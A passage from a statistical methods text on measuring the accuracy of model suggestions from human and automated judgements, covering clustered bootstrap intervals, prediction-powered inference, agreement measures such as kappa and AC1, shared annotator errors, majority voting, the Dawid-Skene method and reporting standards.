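Suppose that any two judgements of options in the same gap have a correlation of 0.3, except judgements of distractors, which are uncorrelated with the others. The standard error of the raw acceptance rate then rises from 0.034 to 0.043, but that of the corrected accuracy falls from 0.081 to 0.070. This fall occurs because a sample that happens to contain many difficult gaps makes both *a* and *s* too low, and the two errors partly cancel in the formula. Ignoring the grouping of judgements by gap can therefore make an interval too narrow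 or too wide.

The bootstrap handles both effects if it draws whole gaps and keeps every judgement that belongs to each one. In a code-review study, the unit would be the programming problem, with all the patches that address it. A second annotator's judgements of the same gaps should stay with those gaps, since they add no new gaps. To compare two models on the same questions, Fiedler resamples the questions and keeps both models' answers to each. Crayton had 300 matched pairs of responses for each comparison, but they came from only 112 questions, so those 112 were the units to resample.

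Resampling gaps shows how much the result might change with other gaps, but not with other annotators. Two annotators are too few for any interval method to estimate well how much the result would change with a different pair.

### Comparing two corrected figures

A difference between two corrected accuracies is more uncertain than either accuracy. If each accuracy has a standard error of 0.081 and researchers measured the error rates separately for each model, the difference has a standard error of 0.115. The corrected accuracies would have to differ by about 23 percentage points before a 95% interval excluded zero.

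Crayton's study of chatbot replies shows the problem with real data. Six models answered questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented film. They were then either asked neutrally to reconsider or told insistently that the thing existed and asked for a direct answer. An automatic scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7% of replies to the neutral request and 51.0% of replies to the insistent one, a difference of 11.3 percentage points.

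Crayton estimated the scorer's error rates from 48 replies for each kind of message and corrected the two percentages separately. The difference fell to 0.032, with a 95% interval from −0.146 to 0.197. This interval is compatible with a large increase in unsupported claims, a large decrease or no change.

Crayton's reference was a second language model that had labelled every reply in the comparison. Its labels gave a difference of 0.070, with an interval from 0.021 to 0.118. Against this reference, the raw difference was 0.043 too high and the corrected difference was 0.038 too low, so the correction barely reduced the error. Labelling the replies directly established the direction of the difference, which the correction could not do.

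### When checking the answers directly takes fewer labels

If researchers have a trusted way to check whether a suggestion is right, they can skip the correction and check a random sample of the model's suggestions. The standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/*m*) for accuracy θ and *m* checked suggestions. At an accuracy of 77%, a five-point margin takes 273 checks, while the correction needs 590 planted items even with unlimited ordinary judgements.

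Choi and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels for automated judges. Their efficiency ratio is the number of labels that direct checking needs divided by the number needed to measure the judge's errors, for the same precision:

θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*)² / [θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − θ)√(*f*(1 − *f*))]²

A ratio above 1 means using the judge saves labels. The annotators in the example have a ratio of 0.46, so one direct check is worth slightly more than two planted items.

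Choi and colleagues calculated this ratio for the language models that checked one another's answers in the experiment described earlier. On the MMLU-Pro test, eight models formed 56 pairs of model and judge. The judges were usually right, but only 6 of the 56 pairs had a ratio above 1. The highest was 1.45, for GPT-5.5 judging the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet its ratio was only 0.25, so correcting its judgements would take four times as many labels as checking the answers directly. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, no pair reached 1.

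Even these results overstate how useful the judges are, because the ratio assumes that judging is free and unlimited, that researchers divide the labels perfectly between right and wrong answers, and that they can find enough of each without extra work. Using the judges' October 2026 prices, Choi and colleagues calculated how much a human label must cost before each of the six pairs saves money, and got figures from about $0.09 to $21.55.

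Lee and colleagues show that a judge equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must recognise at least 85% of each to save labels, a gap of about 0.71. Even then, it saves labels only if the model is right about half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier set of comparisons.

In studies of human annotators, planted items can take less work than trusted checks, even when a study needs twice as many. Researchers know the answers to planted items in advance, so each requires only one ordinary judgement, while a trusted check may take a specialist hours.

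### Checking a random subset and adjusting the rest

Prediction-powered inference, mentioned earlier as a way to correct automated judges, can also correct human ones. Annotators judge all the suggestions quickly, and a slower, trusted method establishes which suggestions in a random subset are right. For code, this could be a thorough set of tests plus an expert review. The estimate is

θ = *a*ᵤ − (*a*ₖ − *r*ₖ)

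where *a*ᵤ is the acceptance rate among the unchecked suggestions, *a*ₖ is the acceptance rate in the checked subset, and *r*ₖ is the share of that subset that is right. The bracket is the annotators' average error.

Suppose annotators accept 126 of 210 suggestions, and researchers check 70 of the 210 at random. They find that 54 of the 70 are right (77.1%), while annotators had accepted 44 of them (62.9%). Annotators accepted 82 of the other 140 (58.6%). The corrected estimate of accuracy is 58.6 − (62.9 − 77.1), or about 73%.

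This formula gives the quick judgements full weight, even when they are poor. A tuned version, PPI++, lets researchers choose the weight λ:

θ = *r*ₖ + λ(*a*ᵤ − *a*ₖ)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the quick judgements. The best λ depends on how closely the quick judgements follow the trusted ones. In the example it is about 0.32, which gives an estimate of 76%. The table shows the standard error for each approach, calculated with the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' comparison of correction methods, assuming *s* = 0.75, *f* = 0.10 and a true accuracy of 77%.

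| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 210 quick judgements and 140 planted items | 0.081 |
| 70 checks, used to estimate *s* and *f* for the correction formula | 0.098 |
| 70 checks, original prediction-powered formula | 0.066 |
| 70 checks alone | 0.050 |
| 70 checks, tuned prediction-powered formula | 0.045 |

With these annotators, the original formula gives a less precise estimate than ignoring the quick judgements. The tuned version is slightly more precise than either, but even with unlimited quick judgements, it would reduce the number of checks needed by only 31%.

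Actual savings have often been small. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used an early form of the tuned method to combine human judgements with automatic scores for summaries and answers to questions. This cut the cost of human evaluation by only 7 to 13%. The automatic scores agreed poorly with people on individual outputs, and people also disagreed with one another. Even an automatic score that perfectly tracked the average human judgement would have cut the cost only to about a third. If the trusted checks are inconsistent, better quick judgements cannot remove the uncertainty this causes.

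Chen and colleagues tested the methods on comparisons between pairs of chatbots, with language models as judges and human votes for 10% of the comparisons. The correction formula gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which is almost uninformative. The original prediction-powered formula gave intervals of 35 to 44 points, and the tuned one 27 to 30. Each sample contained only 41 to 49 human votes, but by the standard formula those votes alone would give narrower intervals, of about 23 to 26 points. The judges' gaps were only 0.14 to 0.46, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful.

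The tuned method is still safer than the correction formula when the gap is small. As Fiedler explains, the best λ approaches zero as the gap does, so the estimate comes to rely on the direct checks instead of becoming unstable. The method also needs no planted items, so it doesn't depend on the transfer assumption, but researchers must check a new random sample for each model.

The choice therefore depends mainly on whether a trusted check exists and what it costs. With the rates in the example and unlimited quick judgements, a five-point margin requires about 188 checks with the tuned method or 590 planted items. If one check costs less than about three ordinary judgements, the checks are both cheaper and safer. A specialist's full study of a damaged passage usually costs much more than that. Planted items are then cheaper, but they must resemble the model's own right and wrong suggestions.

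## Measuring agreement between annotators, and what it says about accuracy

Planted items and trusted checks both depend on suggestions with known answers. Researchers who have none can still ask two or more people to judge the same suggestions and report how well their judgements agree. High agreement shows that annotators are consistent, but they may be consistently wrong. Agreement therefore can't replace *s* and *f* in the correction formula, although under some conditions it limits the values they can take.

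### Five measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two annotators make the same decision. It includes agreement that happens by chance. Two annotators who each accept 60% of suggestions at random will agree on 52% of them on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Most other measures allow for this with the formula

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends choosing a measure by the type of data, the number of annotators and whether any judgements are missing.

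| Measure | When it applies | Chance agreement for accept-or-reject decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two annotators judge the same items | *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), from each annotator's own acceptance rate |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several annotators, with the same number of judgements for every item | *p*² + (1 − *p*)², from the overall acceptance rate |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of annotators, even if some judgements are missing | Almost the same as for Fleiss' kappa |
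| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more annotators, when one answer is much more common than the other | 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.5 |

Fleiss' kappa allows different people to judge different items, and *P*ₒ is the share of pairs of judgements on the same item that match. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also works for rating scales, where it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5.

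When two annotators judge every item, alpha is close to Fleiss' kappa, because both use the overall acceptance rate. James incorrectly states that alpha equals Cohen's kappa in this case. If one annotator accepts 80 of 100 suggestions, the other accepts 60 of those 80, and both reject the remaining 20, Cohen's kappa is 0.55, Fleiss' kappa is 0.52 and alpha is 0.53. The difference between alpha and Cohen's kappa is usually small, but it grows when one annotator is much more lenient than the other.

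### When 90% agreement gives a kappa below zero

Suppose two annotators judge 100 suggestions. Both accept 90 of them, and each accepts 5 that the other rejects. They agree on 90% of the suggestions, but they never reject the same one.

Each annotator accepts 95 suggestions, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905. That is slightly more than the observed 0.90, so Cohen's kappa is negative, at (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Fleiss' kappa and alpha are also about −0.05. For AC1, chance agreement is only 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.89.

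AC1 and Fleiss' kappa differ so much because the chance agreement in AC1 equals the chance disagreement in Fleiss' kappa. Both measures therefore have the same chance agreement when annotators accept half of the suggestions. As the acceptance rate approaches 100%, chance agreement approaches 1 in Fleiss' kappa and 0 in AC1.

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveys how papers on language technology describe their annotators. Pairs of readers checked whether the annotators' countries of origin were reported for each of 71 annotation tasks. They agreed on 88.7% of the tasks, but alpha was −0.05. Those figures fit 63 tasks where neither reader found the information, 8 where only one did, and none where both did. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute the negative alpha to the small number of positive cases and advise against reading it as real disagreement.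 But if these counts are right, the readers disagreed on every task where either of them found the information.

Statisticians disagree about which measure to trust. Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, argued that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains the objection behind this, which is that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, although people don't make all of them by chance. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* supports AC1 with data on the diagnosis of personality disorders. For one disorder, four pairs of raters agreed in 88 to 100% of cases. Kappa ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, while AC1 was closer to the raw agreement, at 0.76 to 1.00.

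AC1 isn't necessarily better than kappa for being closer to the raw agreement. Two people who accept 95% of suggestions without reading them will agree about 90% of the time, and their AC1 will be about 0.90. Their kappa will be about zero, which describes them better. But kappa can underrate careful annotators. If a model is always right and two careful annotators each reject 5% of its suggestions by mistake, their counts will be almost the same as those of the people who didn't read, and their kappa will also be about zero.

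Neither measure distinguishes the careful pair from the careless one, but distractors do, because the careless pair will accept about 95% of those too. A study should at least report the four counts, so that readers can calculate agreement separately for each answer. In this example, it is 95% for acceptances and zero for rejections. In the fallacy study described earlier, Singh and colleagues reported an AC1 of 0.82 but agreement of only 0.50 on the rarest category.

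Researchers often describe kappa values with labels proposed by Richard Landis and Gary Koch: "moderate" from 0.41, "substantial" from 0.61 and "almost perfect" from 0.81. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these limits were arbitrary. The labels are even less suitable for AC1, which is generally higher than kappa on the same data. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying them to AC1.

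### How kappa depends on the error rates

Kappa has a direct link to *s* and *f* if two annotators have the same error rates and make their errors independently. Both then accept a right suggestion with probability *s*² and a wrong one with probability *f*². The share of suggestions that both accept is *s*²θ + *f*²(1 − θ). Subtracting *a*², the share that both would accept by chance, leaves θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*)². The same surplus appears among the suggestions that both reject, and the formula for kappa becomes

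κ = θ(1 − θ)(*s* − *f*)² / [*a*(1 − *a*)]

In the running example (*s* = 0.75, *f* = 0.10, *a* = 0.60 and θ = 0.77), the annotators agree on 67% of suggestions. They would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is about 0.31.

The table keeps the same two annotators and changes only the model.

| True accuracy | Acceptance rate | Bias | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16.5% | +6.5 points | 0.28 |
| 29% | 29% | 0 | 0.42 |
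| 60% | 49% | −11 points | 0.41 |
| 77% | 60% | −17 points | 0.31 |
| 95% | 72% | −23 points | 0.10 |

The annotators are equally good in every row, but on Landis and Koch's scale their agreement is "moderate" for one model and "slight" for another. Kappa is also a poor indicator of bias. It is almost the same for the models with accuracies of 29% and 60%, although the annotators judge the first without bias and underrate the second by 11 points. A low kappa on a very good model may simply mean that there were few wrong suggestions to reject.

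A high kappa is more informative, as long as the annotators' errors are independent. Kappa then can't exceed *s*(1 − *f*), whatever the model's accuracy, where *s* is the share of right suggestions that annotators accept and *f* is the share of wrong ones they accept. A kappa of 0.79 would mean that annotators accept at least 79% of right suggestions and at most 21% of wrong ones. They could still be rejecting a fifth of the right suggestions, and these limits may not hold if annotators tend to make the same errors.

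### Shared errors

Annotators may make the same mistake on the same item because they learned from the same handbook, overlooked the same clue or believed the same confident explanation. Unclear guidelines can also lead everyone to apply the same wrong standard. James warns that experts with similar backgrounds can agree closely while amplifying their shared biases, and that tight deadlines may raise agreement by encouraging superficial judgements.

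Let ρ be the correlation between two annotators' decisions on suggestions of the same kind, right or wrong. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. If κ₀ is the kappa that independent errors would give, the actual value is

κ = κ₀ + ρ(1 − κ₀)

In the running example, kappa rises from 0.31 with independent errors to 0.66 when ρ is 0.5, and to 1 when all errors are shared. The acceptance rate stays at 60% and the bias at 17 points throughout. A reader who saw only the kappas would think the annotators who shared all their errors were the most accurate.

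Having two annotators judge the same gold items can reveal whether they make the same errors. If each annotator rejects 25% of the gold items and their errors are independent, both will reject about 6% of the items. If they make exactly the same errors, both will reject 25%. The same comparison works for distractors that both accept.

Differences in item difficulty also make annotators' errors coincide, even when the annotators have different training and never discuss their work, and they affect kappa in the same way. To find the cause, researchers have to examine the items themselves, for example by checking whether the jointly rejected originals have unusual wording or come from badly damaged passages.

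### What the Akkadian study's kappa suggests

Lazar and colleagues reported kappas of 0.79 for Akkadian and 0.81 for English, based on 150 of the judgements in their study. Landis and Koch's labels would put these almost identical values in different categories. Each kappa covers the model's predictions and the planted items together, so the following calculations for Akkadian are inferences that rest on assumed rates.

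Easy distractors may have raised the published kappa of 0.79. Suppose the 150 items were 30 complete sets, each with three predictions, one original and one distractor. Suppose also that both annotators rejected every distractor and accepted about 80% of the originals and a third of the predictions. They would then have disagreed on 14 or 15 items. If these disagreements were spread evenly over the originals and predictions, kappa for the predictions alone would be about 0.73. If they all concerned predictions, it would be about 0.64. Agreement on the predictions, which is what matters for judging the model, was therefore probably somewhat lower than the published figure, though still well above chance.

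The high kappa may also be a sign of shared errors, because the annotators tended to reject originals. How strong a sign it is depends on how often they rejected them. With the same mix of items, two annotators who accept 90% of right suggestions and 2% of wrong ones would reach a kappa of 0.79 even if their errors were independent. If they accept only 75% of right suggestions, independent errors would give about 0.58, and reaching 0.79 would require a correlation of about 0.5 between their decisions on suggestions of the same kind (right or wrong).

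Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. If the 150 items were independent, the 95% interval around 0.79 would run from about 0.69 to 0.89. It should probably be somewhat wider, because five items came from each gap.

Shared errors are plausible here because the two Assyriologists worked on the same project, and both may have expected the standard phrasing of royal inscriptions where the scribe wrote something less usual. The number of originals that both rejected could show whether they shared errors. If each annotator rejected a quarter of 30 originals, independent errors would produce about 2 joint rejections, and fully shared errors would produce 7 or 8.

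If both annotators made the same errors, the second annotator did little to reduce the bias. A correction based on the planted items would still work, as long as the transfer assumption holds.

### What majority voting does to *s* and *f*

Many studies combine several people's judgements into one decision. A majority vote of three annotators accepts a suggestion if at least two of them accept it. If their errors are independent, the vote's sensitivity is 3*s*² − 2*s*³ and its false-positive rate is 3*f*² − 2*f*³. The table compares majority voting with other rules for three annotators who each have the usual *s* of 0.75 and *f* of 0.10.

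| Rule for accepting a suggestion | *s* | *f* | Discrimination gap | Acceptance rate if the model is right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator accepts it | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 60% |
| At least two of three accept it | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 66% |
| All three accept it | 0.42 | 0.001 | 0.42 | 32% |
| At least one of three accepts it | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 82% |

Majority voting improves both rates here and reduces the bias from 17 points to 11. Five annotators would reduce it to 8. Requiring all three annotators to agree would make the model look far less accurate than it is.

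Majority voting reduces only errors that each annotator makes less than half the time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues described earlier, evaluators accepted 65% of a trained model's wrong answers. A majority of three such evaluators with independent errors would accept 72%.

Shared errors limit the benefit of majority voting. If annotators always make the same errors, voting leaves *s* and *f* unchanged. If all three annotators make the same decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, voting raises *s* only to 0.80.

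A study that reports majority decisions must use error rates for majority decisions in the correction. In the example, the majority accepts 66% of suggestions. Correcting that rate with one annotator's *s* and *f* would give an accuracy of 85% instead of 77%. Researchers can avoid this by having all three annotators judge the planted items and applying the same voting rule to those judgements.

Some studies use the majority label as the correct answer. In *NEGT2IBENCH*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) collected three people's labels for each of 600 AI-generated images and used the majority label to test programs that check whether an image matches its description. Their own program reached a kappa of 0.72 against the majority, while individual annotators reached 0.66 against the other two. Elfatairy and colleagues point out that a majority of three is a less noisy reference, so a program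 can beat the human figure partly for that reason. The higher kappa therefore doesn't show that the program was more accurate than a person. Neither figure can be used to detect mistakes that most annotators make.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

A majority vote gives every annotator equal weight, even if one is much more accurate than the rest. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without any known answers. For accept-or-reject decisions it works as follows:

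1. Give each suggestion a starting probability of being right, such as the share of annotators who accepted it.
2. Estimate each annotator's *s* and *f* as if these probabilities were known. A suggestion with a probability of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a right suggestion and 0.2 of a wrong one. The average probability is the estimate of θ.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability that each suggestion is right, given who accepted and who rejected it.
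4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates an accuracy of 77% and the usual rates for three annotators, who each accept 75% of right suggestions and 10% of wrong ones. When one annotator accepts a suggestion and the other two reject it, step 3 compares the probability that the suggestion is right and gets these votes, which is 0.77 × 0.75 × 0.25², or 0.036, with the probability that it is wrong and gets them, which is 0.23 × 0.10 × 0.90², or 0.019. The suggestion therefore has a 66% chance of being right, although a majority vote would reject it. A single acceptance is stronger evidence than a single rejection because these annotators often reject right suggestions but rarely accept wrong ones.

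The method needs at least three annotators. With two, there are five unknown rates (θ and each annotator's *s* and *f*), but the data provide only three independent frequencies: how often both accept, only the first accepts, and only the second accepts. The Akkadian study could not have used the method without further assumptions. Researchers must also assume that annotators are better than chance, since swapping "right" and "wrong" throughout would fit the data equally well.

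The method's main assumption is that annotators make their errors independently. Suppose three annotators always make the same decisions, accepting 60% of a model's suggestions although 77% are correct. The simplest explanation of their perfect agreement is that they never make mistakes. The method therefore estimates the accuracy as 60%, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0 for all three annotators.

Partly shared errors also bias the estimate. If the three annotators make an identical decision half the time and decide independently otherwise, the method applied to a large data set estimates an accuracy of 64%, with *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.07, when the true values are 77%, 0.75 and 0.10. Most of the bias remains, and the annotators appear far better than they are. More suggestions would not help, because they would only narrow the uncertainty around the same wrong estimate.

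With three annotators, the method has as many unknown rates as there are independent facts in the data, so it can fit their decisions perfectly even when its estimates are wrong. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing its estimates of *s* and *f* with the rates on planted items. They can also include the planted items in the calculation and fix their probabilities at 1 or 0. This constrains the estimates, but the model's own suggestions may still bias them if the annotators share errors. When there are enough planted items, the Rogan–Gladen formula is safer because it doesn't require independent annotators.

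### When annotators do not share a standard

Low agreement can mean that annotators make many mistakes, or that they have different standards for what counts as right. Researchers can use planted gold items to correct for mistakes, but not for different standards, because annotators may disagree about whether a gold item is right.

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) describes a pilot study in astronomy that had this problem. Programs read papers published up to a certain date and proposed research questions. Judges then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether scientists had since answered each question, partly addressed it, raised it independently without resolving it, or ignored it. They also judged whether the later papers supported or refuted the assumption behind each question.

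A non-expert involved in the project and a professional annotation team independently labelled the same 90 questions. They chose the same label for only 41 to 44% of the questions, and kappa was 0.17 for both kinds of judgement. The instructions included definitions, worked examples and an order in which to make the decisions.

Five language models also labelled the questions. They had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional team on the fate of each question, so they agreed with the professionals about as well as the non-expert did. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. Comparing only these two would have made the labels look much more reliable.

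The main judge, GPT-4.1, was also consistent when Mao repeated the test unchanged, with a kappa of at least 0.91 between its earlier and later answers. The kappa fell to 0.57 when Mao replaced the label names with neutral codes but kept the definitions. The model's answers had therefore depended partly on what the names suggested, which repeating the unchanged test would not have revealed.

Mao concludes that the set of labels, rather than the judges, caused the poor agreement, and calls figures such as the share of questions answered "rater-relative". This is reasonable but not certain. One of the two human judges was a non-expert, and Mao notes that people may have differed in how sceptically they judged whether a paper had "substantially" answered a question. Two professional teams might have agreed much better. With only one pair of human judges, we can't tell whether the disagreement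 came from vague labels or a lack of expertise.

The result still matters for correcting such figures, because if judges can't agree on what "answered" means, there is no single true accuracy to recover. Mao proposes using fewer labels, replacing broad definitions with conditions that people can check, and requiring good agreement between humans before testing any automated judge. An accept-or-reject study could test its standard in a pilot by asking annotators to discuss their disagreements. If one of them usually says "I missed that", the disagreements are mistakes, but if both understand the evidence and still disagree, the standard needs more work.

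Comparisons between systems depend less on the choice of judge than the percentages do. Mao tested four conclusions about which system did better, using three models as judges. Nine of the twelve results matched the original conclusions and the other three were ties. The comparisons may therefore hold across judges, but the judges may also agree because they share a preference for one system's style.

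One of Mao's checks did not require people to agree on the labels. GPT-4.1 judged each question again, but with papers retrieved for a different question. It still judged that researchers had taken up 20% of the questions, compared with 74% when it saw the right papers. This suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.20 on easy items, and the rate may be higher for papers that are closely related to a question but don't address it.

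### What studies report, and what they should

Two surveys from 2026 show how often papers give readers enough information to assess human judgements. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. All 284 used people to evaluate long texts written by language models, most often through yes-or-no judgements.

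| Information | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
| Number of items judged | 85% |
| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement, among papers that report more than one annotator | 51% |
| How annotators' disagreements were resolved | about 30% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |

No paper used a statistical calculation to choose its sample size. The typical study had three annotators and 170 items. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however incomplete, so their figures tend to be high. Their readers agreed on 81% of yes-or-no questions about the papers, with a kappa of 0.51, so the percentages are approximate.

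Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. About 66% of tasks from 2018 to 2021 had no measure of agreement, compared with 58% of tasks from 2022 to 2025. Some of these tasks didn't need one, for example because only one person judged each item. Papers that used annotation to evaluate a model gave fewer details than those that used it to build a data set, even though the evaluation often supported the paper's main claim.

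The survey recorded 26 kinds of information about each task, including annotators' pay, training and political orientation, but not their error rate on items with known answers. Readers need that error rate to correct an acceptance rate, so better reporting of the usual details would not be enough.

For an accuracy figure based on plausibility judgements, a study should report:

- **The annotators.** How many there were, what they knew about the subject, what training they had and whether they were also authors of the study.
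- **The overlap.** How many items more than one person judged, and whether researchers chose those items at random.
- **Agreement on the model's suggestions.** This should be separate from agreement on planted items. For two annotators, the four counts (both accept, only the first accepts, only the second accepts, both reject) let readers calculate any measure they prefer.
- **Each annotator's *s* and *f*.** The counts behind the rates matter as much as the rates, since 3 of 4 and 75 of 100 both give 0.75.
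- **Joint errors on planted items.** The number of gold items that both annotators rejected, and of distractors that both accepted, shows whether they tend to make the same mistakes.
- **Intervals.** Agreement, the error rates and the corrected accuracy all need them.
- **How disputes were settled.** If annotators voted or discussed their disagreements, the planted items should have gone through the same process.

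Discussion between annotators can help them catch mistakes, or let one confident person persuade the others. Either way it changes *s* and *f*, so error rates from before the discussion no longer describe the decisions that produced the published figure.
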